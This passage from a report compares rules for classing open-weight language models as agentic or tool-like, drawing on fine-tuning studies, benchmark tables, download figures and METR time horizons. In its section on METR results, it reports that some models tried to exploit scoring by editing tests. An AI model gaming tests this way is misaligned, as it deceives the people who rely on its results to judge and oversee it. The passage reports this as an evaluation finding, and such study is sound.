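J = η E_agent[log π(y|x)] + (1 − η) E_chat[log π(y|x)],

where η is the weight on the trajectories. The best value in their tests was 0.2, so most of the weight was on ordinary chat.

In the simulated household, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6% to 86%, above GPT-4's 78%. The more important test used six kinds of task that were not in the training data. On a scale where 1 is the average of the tested models, the largest model rose from 0.51 to 1.40, close to GPT-3.5's 1.49. Its overall score for knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat hardly changed. The paper does not report a cost.

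Zeng and colleagues suspect that Llama 2-Chat already had agent abilities and that the training activated them. They note that AgentLM made far fewer elementary errors, such as repeating an action or choosing an invalid one. A control experiment supports their explanation only for the largest model. After training on chat alone, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models scored 0.64 and 0.81 on the unfamiliar tasks, about the same as the 0.67 and 0.78 they scored with trajectories included. At 70 billion parameters, including trajectories raised the score from 0.98 to 1.40.

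AgentLM is agentic under the broad form of the training rule but tool-like under the narrow form, because it was trained only by imitation. Llama 2-Chat itself remains tool-like, but within months of its release that classification no longer fit every model built from its weights.

### A tool-call format and 491 trajectories

In 2024, the chip company Groq published copies of Llama 3 8B and 70B trained for function calling, which Meta's originals lacked. Groq trained them with a company called Glaive on synthetic data, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the 8B copy scored 89.1%, then the third-highest score, and the 70B copy scored 90.8%, then the highest. Groq does not state the cost or the scores before training.

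Groq's model card documents the added format. Function descriptions go into the system message, and the model writes each call as a JSON object between two tags. The card's example is a single request for the weather in San Francisco, and neither document describes training on multi-step tasks. Groq recommends sending ordinary questions to an unmodified Llama 3. The interface rule therefore puts Llama 3 and Groq's copy in different classes because of a skill that may involve only one step, while the training rule lists both as "no agent training disclosed".

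Training models for longer tasks required different data. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues assembled 2,438 real repair tasks from 11 Python projects not used in SWE-bench. Setting up the software for these tasks took about 200 hours of human work. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, Alibaba's programming version of Qwen2.5, on 491 successful trajectories produced by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging about 19 turns each.

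Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 1.8% to 10.6%. Part of the gain probably came from repeating actions less often. The smaller model repeated the same action three times in a row in 39.6% of its attempts before training and 21.0% afterwards. When Pan and colleagues added 868 successful attempts by their own fine-tuned model to the training data, its score on the related SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%, so the method still depended on imitating stronger models.

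None of these copies came near the 50% line. The best one scored 32.0%, even when it made 16 attempts at each problem and another trained model chose among them.

### From reinforcement learning to a $2,000 agent

Several projects in 2025 turned to RL. SWE-RL trained a Llama 3 model on records of open-source software development, with a simple rule-based reward. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-RL's aim as better reasoning, which sounds closer to R1's training than to Kimi K2's. The paper's comparison of coding agents also lists DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained by RL, at 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.4% for Qwen3-32B itself. Kimi-Dev, built on Qwen2.5-72B, is listed at 48.6%. All these scores are for a context length of about 32,000 tokens.

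The last figure is a multi-step score for Qwen3-32B, which the performance rule could not previously classify. On this evidence the model is far below the line, but Alibaba had trained it as an agent by RL. DeepSWE's developers therefore started with an agentic release and made it much better at one kind of work, rather than converting a tool-like model.

Shen and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, wanted a method that a small team could afford. They used an open-weight teacher model to make their training data in four steps.

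1. **First attempt.** The teacher receives a randomly chosen function from a software project and a vague instruction that some kind of bug is related to it. It explores the code and makes a change.
2. **Description.** The teacher writes up the change in the style of a request that a programmer might post.
3. **Second attempt.** The teacher starts again from the original code and tries to reproduce the change from the description alone.
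4. **Comparison.** A program calculates r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|, where P₁ and P₂ are the lines changed in the first and second attempts.

No step requires a test suite for the software, which removes much of the work that went into SWE-Gym. The comparison also made little difference, since trajectories with *r* = 0 were about as useful for training as those with *r* = 1, up to the 7,400 examples tested. In AgentTuning, by contrast, training on unfiltered trajectories had clearly hurt performance. Shen and colleagues suggest that early gains come from learning to navigate a project and turn an intention into an edit, and that correct examples may matter more later.

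| Training examples for Qwen3-32B | Total cost | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.4% |
| 400 | $37–75 | 33.5% |
| 3,000 | $275–560 | 39.7% |
| 7,400 | $679–1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $1,469–2,987 | 46.6% |

These runs used GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. The lower cost applies if the tuner pays a hosting service for the teacher's output, and the higher one if the tuner runs the teacher on its own machines. With the stronger GLM-4.6 as teacher, the finished model, SERA-32B, scored 49.5% for about $2,000. All the models used were open-weight, so no company could have stopped the project by refusing to sell access.

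The same SERA-32B weights also cross the 50% line at a context length of about 64,000 tokens, scoring 54.2%. A performance rule would therefore have to fix the context length along with the number of attempts. Shen and colleagues tested the model only on SWE-bench Verified. When they used it for their own programming in Claude Code, it worked well but tried to call a "submit" tool that did not exist there, a leftover from its training scaffold.

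The SWE-HERO models started from the same Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct releases as SWE-Gym's. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports training them with supervised fine-tuning alone, first on trajectories in which the agent could not run code and then on trajectories in which it could.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | Unmodified | SWE-Gym, December 2024 | First stage of SWE-HERO, April 2026 | Both stages |
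|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.8% | 10.6% | 46.8% | 52.7% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% | 16.4% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 20.6% | 57.5% | 62.2% |

Both groups used the OpenHands scaffold, but possibly with different versions or limits, so some of the difference may come from the setup. But both experiments started from the same Alibaba weights. The 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 went from solving almost nothing to passing the performance rule because other people had produced better training data.

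The supply of such data keeps growing. *daVinci-Env* (2026) introduces a public collection of 45,320 software environments, and models with 32 and 72 billion parameters fine-tuned on it solved 62.4% and 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified. RL no longer requires a large cluster. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes RL runs that trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Each run took 168 to 401 GPU-hours on one machine with eight GPUs, or roughly one to two days.

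### Base models in a scaffold that suits them

Ordinary agent scaffolds suit base models poorly because these models have not learned to obey a system prompt or keep to a tool-call format. A common response was to avoid running them as agents at all. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered doing so "not feasible" and instead, in *APTBench*, turned recorded trajectories into multiple-choice and text-completion questions.

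A year later, a team with several of the same members did run them. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and adapted the scaffold with a method they call ASAP.

1. **Opening.** They take the first three steps from an attempt at the same task by a finished agentic model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7) and present them as a log. Headings introduce the reasoning, and tags mark the commands and their results.
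2. **Continuation.** The base model continues the log with some reasoning and a command.
3. **Execution.** The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the log and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps.
4. **Recovery.** If the model submits its work without having edited anything, or keeps repeating an action, the scaffold adds one short hint. If the same problem recurs, the attempt ends.

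The researchers gave every base model the same opening for a given task and checked that the openings did not contain the fix. Each model attempted each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified eight times. Pass@8 counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Base model | Pass@1, SWE-agent | Pass@8, SWE-agent | Solved all eight times | Pass@1, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base | 7.1% | 23.0% | 0 | 4.7% |
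| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 7.4% | 24.2% | 0 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 16.0% | 41.4% | 4 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 21.9% | 46.6% | 16 | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 34.2% | 56.2% | 67 | 39.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 37.7% | 59.4% | 82 | 37.5% |

All six models score below the rule's 50% threshold at pass@1. The best two, from Alibaba and Xiaomi, would meet it if one success in eight attempts counted, and they solved more problems per attempt than SWE-Gym's fine-tuned agents did in 2024.

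Memorised fixes may account for some of these successes, but probably not all. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base also completed 26.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and answered 26.3% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research with a search tool. Only 17 of 24,000 software attempts appeared to search for an existing solution, so looking up answers online was not a serious problem.

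Post-training still makes a large difference, mostly in reliability. The finished MiMo-V2.5 solved 74.0% of tasks in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, and the finished Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 49.4%. After a failed test, Qwen's base model made a valid new edit in 31.8% of cases, compared with 63.8% for the finished model. MiMo's base model often kept exploring and never started editing, and about a third of its attempts left the code unchanged.

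### Trajectories in pretraining

Qin and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-parameter model at nine points during pretraining to find out when this ability appears. The table gives the model's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified at the end of each of the last four stages.

| Stage | Training data | Context length | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better text, questions and answers, instructions | 8,000 tokens | 10.2% |
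| 3 | Trajectory-like data added | 32,000 | 27.3% |
| 4 | Trajectory-like data continued | 128,000 | 30.0% |
| 5 | Trajectory-like data continued | 256,000 | 30.7% |

The score rose most when the developers added text resembling agents' trajectories. In the same stage, they also extended the context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Later extensions brought only small gains, but the step to 32,000 may still have mattered, since a typical SWE-Gym trajectory is about 19,000 tokens long.

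The model's behaviour gives some support to the explanation based on data. By the end of stage 2, 97% of its tool calls were valid, but only 36% of its attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code. In stage 3 that share rose to 64%, and the model tested its work more often and got stuck in loops less. It had learned the form of tool use before it saw any trajectories, and in stage 3 it got better at the work itself, though a longer context could also have helped it keep track of that work.

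*APTBench* also attributes differences between base models to their data. Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than the similar-sized SmolLM3-3B on the benchmark's software questions, but those models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,682 of the questions and also found that 43% did not have exactly one correct answer. Trajectories in the training data don't guarantee a high score. *APTBench* cites GLM-4.5 as an example of agent-oriented pretraining, yet its base model had a solve rate of only 16.0% in the ASAP tests, lower than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

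The change also makes the term "base model" less clear. Stage 2 included instruction-following data and stage 3 included trajectories, both of which developers used to save for post-training. Someone who downloads such a base model gets weights already trained on examples of agents at work.

### Why other base models scored zero

Yu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified with only the task statement and no borrowed opening, and five of the models solved none of the tasks.

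In a second test, they placed each base model near the end of a successful attempt by a stronger model. They located the decisive step,

T* = min{T : V(P_T) = 1},

where P_T is the total change to the code after step *T*, and *V* is 1 if that change passes the task's tests. The base model received everything before T* and had up to three steps to finish the repair. The table shows how often at least one of 32 tries succeeded, on 98 problems.

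| Base model | From the start | From the decisive step, any of 32 tries | Finished release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 0.0% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-Base | 0.0% | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 20.2% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-Base | 0.0% | 58.2% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Base | 0.0% | 35.7% | 38.8% |

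The second test is far easier, because another model has already done the diagnosis and only one of 32 tries has to succeed. But it shows that the zeros in the first column don't mean these models can't write a repair. V4-Pro-Base could often complete one after another model's diagnosis, even though it couldn't start the job itself.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base is the only base model that both teams ran on whole tasks, and their results for it are compatible. It solved 20.2% in the tests by Yu and colleagues. On a sample of 100 problems, it solved 24.0% in the ASAP scaffold without a borrowed opening and 33.0% with one. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 28.0% without an opening and 42.0% with one. The opening raised Qwen's score by 9 points and MiMo's by 14, but both models solved some problems without it.

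The format of the log mattered more. When Qin and colleagues kept the opening but wrote everything in JSON, Qwen's score fell from 33.0% to 4.3% and MiMo's from 42.0% to 14.7%. Yu and colleagues saw this kind of failure while preparing their second test. When they prompted one base model to act, 48% of its outputs continued as prose, and more than half of those contained an invented tool result or user message. The model was continuing the transcript as a document instead of taking its turn. On a small set of problems, supplying the first few characters of each tool call raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%.

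Both findings can be true because a base model may be unable to operate an ordinary scaffold but still do much of the work in one written for it. Yu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model did better than the others because it was familiar with text from agents, which fits the results on trajectory data. Nobody has published ASAP scores for the DeepSeek and Nemotron base models, so it is unknown how many of the zeros would disappear.

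The borrowed opening shows the format, but it can also reveal how a project is organised or which files look relevant, so part of a base model's success is due to the model that explored first. Replacing the openings with ones from a different model changed the scores by at most three points, but the new openings came from the same tasks and could contain similar clues. An opening from an unrelated task would show how much the format contributes on its own.

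### Which rule fails where

The interface rule fails on base models. It classes them as tool-like because their developers have not taught them a documented tool-call format, yet one of them, MiMo-V2.5-Base, solved more than a third of a multi-step test. The rule can also miss a fine-tuned copy trained on agent trajectories in an ordinary chat format. Zeng and colleagues converted AgentLM's training data to such a format, and a tuner can do the same with any other trajectories.

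The training rule works better for fine-tuned copies, because each copy is a separate release with its own training. AgentLM, SERA-32B and the SWE-HERO models are agentic under the broad form. The narrow form excludes AgentLM and also SWE-HERO, even though SWE-HERO passes the performance rule at all three sizes. Neither the original models nor these copies had any disclosed RL agent training. Both forms depend on disclosure, and someone who fine-tunes a model at home may publish nothing about the data.

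The training rule covers supervised fine-tuning and RL, but a developer can also put the same trajectories into a base model's pretraining data. The broad form of the rule should count those too if they include tool results. Applying it this way would require developers to describe their pretraining data, which they often keep secret, and someone would have to decide how many trajectories among trillions of words are enough.

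Under the performance rule, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct falls 48 points short, while its SWE-HERO fine-tuned copy passes. A base model can score zero with one scaffold and respectably with another. A rule based on the best known scaffold would be fairer, but a base model's classification would hold only until someone wrote a better scaffold.

Yu and colleagues offer a way to estimate what a base model could become. They measure how probable it finds the action at the decisive step, in bits per byte:

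BPB = −(1/|B|) Σ_j log₂ p(t_j | everything before t_j),

where the t_j are the tokens of that action and |B| is its length in bytes. A lower value means that the model was less surprised. Across ten base models, the order by this measure agreed closely with the order of the finished releases on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.96. That could help an authority decide which base models to examine first. It doesn't supply a class, because the outcome also depends on the post-training. A light fine-tune by Qin and colleagues left Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 37.5%, while a larger one by Yu and colleagues brought it to 61.2%.

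### Sorting by lineage

The examples suggest that giving every fine-tuned copy its parent's class would often put the copy in the wrong class. This method would be simple, because inspectors would only have to trace each of the thousands of copies to a release already on the list, rather than investigate it. The table uses the broad form of the training rule for every model except gpt-oss-safeguard, which is classed by purpose.

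| Parent | Copy | Parent's class | Copy's class by its own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | AgentLM | Tool-like | Agentic |
| Qwen3-32B | SERA-32B | Agentic | Agentic |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard | Agentic | Tool-like |
| DeepSeek V3's base model | R1 | No agent training disclosed | Probably tool-like |
| DeepSeek V3's base model | V3.1 | No agent training disclosed | Agentic |

Giving each model its parent's class would mislabel AgentLM as tool-like, though it is the kind of model that people worried about agents would most want to catch. Anyone could train a model listed as tool-like on agent trajectories and keep the label. The same rule would class OpenAI's content filter as an agent because of the model it came from. DeepSeek V3's base model has descendants in both classes, so no class assigned to it could be right for all of them.

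Tracing a model's weights also doesn't show where its skill came from. SERA-32B's weights come from Qwen3-32B, but it was trained on trajectories from GLM-4.6. Counting the teacher as a second parent would raise the same problems as with Qwen3-8B and its teachers.

The rule could instead reclassify a release as agentic once someone has made an agent from it. That would be closer to the Sanders and Casar bill's wording about systems that "can easily be modified", and SERA's costs suggest how easy such modification has become. But Llama 2-Chat would then have changed class in October 2023 with no change to its weights, and in time few capable text generators would remain in the tool-like class.

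Lineage is a good guide to the class of copies that involve no new training. The Hugging Face page for Groq's smaller model lists 15 quantized versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. These can reasonably take their parent's class under the interface and training rules, although heavy compression could lower a test score. The page also lists seven further fine-tunes, each of which needs to be classified by its own training.

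## The whole stock in December 2026, sorted by three rules

Of 25 prominent releases from Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, ten are classed as agentic, three as tool-like and twelve as borderline. The table applies the interface rule, the broad form of the training rule and the performance rule to each release. "Yes" means the release is agentic under that rule, and "no" means it is tool-like.

Some verdicts rest on strong inference, such as those on DeepSeek V3's function calling, Kimi K3's agent training and V3.2-Speciale's lack of it. "Unknown" usually means that evidence is missing, but DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528 have multi-step scores that are too close to 50% for a firm "no".

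Under a strict reading, a single unknown makes a release borderline, and eight of the 25 would be agentic, 17 borderline and none tool-like. The overall class in the table is more lenient. It requires only two matching verdicts, provided the third rule does not contradict them.

The last column gives total Hugging Face downloads up to May 23, 2026, in millions. The figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which lists the ten most downloaded releases in each of seven size classes. A dash means the release is not on its lists.

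| Release | Date | Interface | Training | Performance | Overall class | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | July 2023 | No | No | Unknown | Tool-like | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | December 2023 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 58.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | December 2023 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | April 2024 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 42.0 |
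| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | May 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Agentic | 152.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 133.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | December 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 16.5 |
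| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | No | No | Unknown | Tool-like | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | March 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Borderline | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | – |
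| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | 37.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | No | No | Unknown | Tool-like | – |
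| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agentic | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Agentic | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline | – |

### How often the rules agree

Only nine of the 25 releases can be classified by all three rules. The rules agree that eight of these are agentic, all released in July 2025 or later. They disagree on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba trained as an agent but which solved only 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified. They nearly disagreed on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as well, because it scored 69.2% in one set of results but 49.4% with another scaffold.

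The interface and training rules agree on all 14 releases that both can classify, with 11 yeses and three noes. The interface rule also classifies ten releases that the training rule can't. If developers disclosed the missing training details for those ten, the rules could turn out to agree on anywhere from 14 of the 24 releases (58%) to all 24.

Seven of those ten have a tool-call format but no disclosed agent training: Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, V3-0324, R1-0528 and Qwen3-8B. A statement from the model's developer (Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI or DeepSeek) could settle each case. The other three, Mistral 7B v0.2, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, lack the format, and their developers have not said enough about their training.

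The narrow form of the training rule produces more disagreements. It classes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B as tool-like, while the interface rule classes them as agentic. On a strict reading, it also classes DeepSeek V4-Pro, which passes the other two rules, and arguably GLM-4.5 as tool-like.

### The agentic share, by releases and by downloads

The 17 releases with download figures total 730.7 million downloads. Here is the agentic share under each rule, counting every unknown as not agentic.

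| Measure | Interface | Training | Performance | Overall class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | 18/25 = 72% | 11/25 = 44% | 8/25 = 32% | 10/25 = 40% |
| Downloads, in millions | 579.1/730.7 = 79% | 308.6/730.7 = 42% | 122.1/730.7 = 17% | 274.5/730.7 = 38% |

The agentic share depends more on the rule than on the measure. By downloads, it is 79% under the interface rule and 17% under the performance rule.

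The overall agentic shares of releases (40%) and downloads (38%) are close only by coincidence. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for 152.4 million of the 274.5 million agentic downloads, and its classification is the least certain of the agentic entries in the table because Meta's account of the training mainly describes the 405-billion-parameter version. Counting it as borderline would reduce the agentic share to 36% of releases (9/25) and 17% of downloads (122.1/730.7).

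Missing download figures matter much less. Five agentic releases that were probably out by May 2026 are not on the list, so each had fewer downloads than the tenth-placed release of its size. That limit is 3.8 million for each of the four largest and 15.5 million for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Adding all 30.7 million would raise the agentic share only from 38% to 40%.

The table is a selection of well-known releases, so 40% is not an estimate for the whole stock. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models, and in June 2026 Hugging Face hosted nearly three million models of all kinds. Counting them all equally would make little sense because, according to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% of models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

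The full list in *The ATOM Report* covers 70 releases with a total of 2,352.8 million downloads. Of the eight releases that pass all our rules, only the two gpt-oss models and DeepSeek V3.2 are on the list, and their 122.1 million downloads make up 5.2% of the total. The 20 releases with fewer than five billion parameters account for 49%. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 175 million downloads, a tool-call format and no disclosed agent training.

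Small models are cheap to run, so raw downloads always favour them. Lambert and Brand correct for this with a relative adoption metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

Here D is the number of downloads of model *m* in the first *t* days after its release, and C₁₀, the reference count, is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among a reference group of models in the same size class *b*. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 20.3 times its reference count. Kimi K2.5 had 9.6 times its reference count after 90 days, and GLM-5 had 7.4 times. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its reference count. Many large agentic releases are therefore popular for their size, even though they account for a small share of all downloads.

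### Derivatives are harder to sort

Derivatives are models that other people have built from a release, for instance by fine-tuning it. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. The Qwen figure is 2.6 times Meta's total, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Qwen therefore accounts for about 52% of the roughly 292,000 derivatives of these three developers' models.

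The family totals can't be converted into an agentic share because they don't separate the models within a family. Qwen, for example, includes both the borderline Qwen2.5-7B and the agentic Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Most Qwen derivatives probably have parents that pass the interface rule, because Qwen became a popular starting point mainly after Qwen2.5. Far fewer are likely to have a parent known to pass the performance rule. Whatever its parent, each derivative would also need to be judged on its own training, as AgentLM and gpt-oss-safeguard show.

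The parents of new derivatives did change. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. They count only derivatives that name a tracked model as their parent and have more than five downloads, and they leave out copies repackaged for home computers.

Other definitions give very different totals. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure from the same month. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by mid-2025 over 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag, which may explain the difference.

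### What downloads leave out

Hugging Face counts a download whenever software requests a model file. A company can download a release once and serve a million customers from that copy, while an automated test may download the same small model every night. Lambert and Brand warn about both problems and note that developers also distribute models through other sites, such as ModelScope. A cumulative count also doesn't fall when someone deletes a copy.

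Download counts can differ widely between sources. Alibaba told Fortune that its open-weight models had more than three billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, and six months at that rate would give about 920 million. Alibaba may have included other platforms or counted differently.

Hosted use also differs from downloads. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly token counts for its ten most-used open models. Meta's share of those tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although people continued to download Llama. MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% by January 2026 despite few downloads. OpenRouter's figures exclude models outside the monthly top ten and everything people run on their own machines, so they can't replace download counts either.

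The most detailed historical record, *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Its data end in August 2025, just as clearly agentic releases began to appear, so it mostly describes the older stock.

### Old releases stay in use

New releases have not displaced the old ones. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, counting models of every type. This is partly because older models have had longer to accumulate downloads, but they also remain in demand. In a June 2026 listing on Hugging Face, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 8.79 million recent downloads, nearly twice the 4.87 million of the newer gpt-oss-20b. Even Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta replaced about three months after its release, had 1.03 million.

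Updates do not necessarily replace their predecessors. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 has 58.7 million downloads in total and v0.3 has 31.3 million, although v0.3 came out five months later and added function calling. A rule that restricted v0.3 because of its interface would leave the more downloaded version unrestricted.

Llama 2 was also still available three years after its release. Meta offered the weights on its own page in July 2026. In September, TheBloke's *Llama 2 7B* offered a copy, in a format for home computers, that would not disappear if Meta removed its page.

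In February 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas announced a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into it and offered access through a chatbot and a programming interface. The model was then 19 months old. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) notes that Taalas compressed the parameters heavily, to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits each. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator, so it is evidence that a model can be built into hardware, but not that many such chips are in use.

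This chip's model has its weights fixed in silicon, so a software update can't replace it, but users may still be able to change what it does. CNX Software (2026) reports that the chip supports low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights that a user can train while the original weights stay fixed. In principle, an owner could use an adapter to add agent training, which could change the model's class.

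### Two groups or a continuum

If the two classes were natural groups, tests of several generations of models on one scale should show a gap between them. The nonprofit METR ran such a test on six open-weight models in 2025. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

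METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. R1's horizon is 26.9 minutes, and its curve implies a success rate of about 35% on tasks that take a person an hour.

Every model attempted each of 131 tasks eight times in METR's scaffold, and the estimates also use short tasks from another collection. The table shows the overall classes from above. Qwen2.5-72B is borderline for the same reasons as the 7-billion-parameter version.

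| Model | Class | 50% horizon, minutes | Confidence interval | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Not classified | 2.2 | 0.7–4.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Borderline | 5.2 | 2.2–10.8 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Borderline | 18.5 | 8.8–34.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | Borderline | 23.1 | 11.0–41.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Tool-like | 26.9 | 13.7–50.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Borderline | 31.2 | 13.0–63.9 | 3.8 |

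The largest jump, from 5.2 to 18.5 minutes, is between two borderline releases. R1, which DeepSeek trained without tools, is close to V3-0324 and R1-0528, which both have function calling. At 80% reliability, R1-0528 is below R1, though the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists horizons of about 45 minutes for gpt-oss-120b and 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, two later additions from the agentic class. These are the highest of the eight models, but gpt-oss-120b's horizon is within R1's confidence interval. The results look more like a continuum than two groups, although eight models are too few to rule out a gap.

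METR spent only about one workday adapting its setup to each of the first six models, and better scaffolds might have changed their order. It also gave the two R1 models four times as many tokens as the others, though it expected extra tokens to help only Qwen2.5-72B. As of May 2026, the newest open-weight model in its log was Kimi K2 Thinking.

Attempts to cheat do not separate the classes either. METR checked the runs for attempts to exploit the scoring, such as editing the tests, and found 15 by R1-0528, ten by V3 and two each by R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. These counts are small for 1,048 runs per model, but a model can evidently look for an illegitimate shortcut without agent training.

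Developers' demonstrations use a different measure. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 designed, optimised and verified a small chip in a single 48-hour autonomous run. This is good evidence that K3 can work as an agent, but it does not give K3 a 48-hour time horizon, because a time horizon is based on how long an expert would need for the task, not how long the model ran.

Badly matched tests can create a false impression of two groups. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to compare 324 open models of different ages. The current version of the index is so hard for early models that Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B score near the floor, and a weaker model from the same period ranks above them. A chart of these scores would show old models bunched at the bottom and new ones spread out above, whether or not the old ones differed in skill.

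### Labels that catalogues already use

Some model catalogues already label models as agentic. In January 2026, a search for "agentic" in NVIDIA's catalogue returned 12 models. Six had the tag "agentic" and a seventh, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had the tag "agentic coding". For the other five, only the descriptions mentioned agents.

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus had the tag, which fits the evidence on their training. DeepSeek V3.2 lacked it, although DeepSeek trained it on about 85,000 agent tasks and NVIDIA's own description includes the phrase "integrated agentic tools". Mistral-Nemotron also lacked the tag, despite being "built for agentic workflows".

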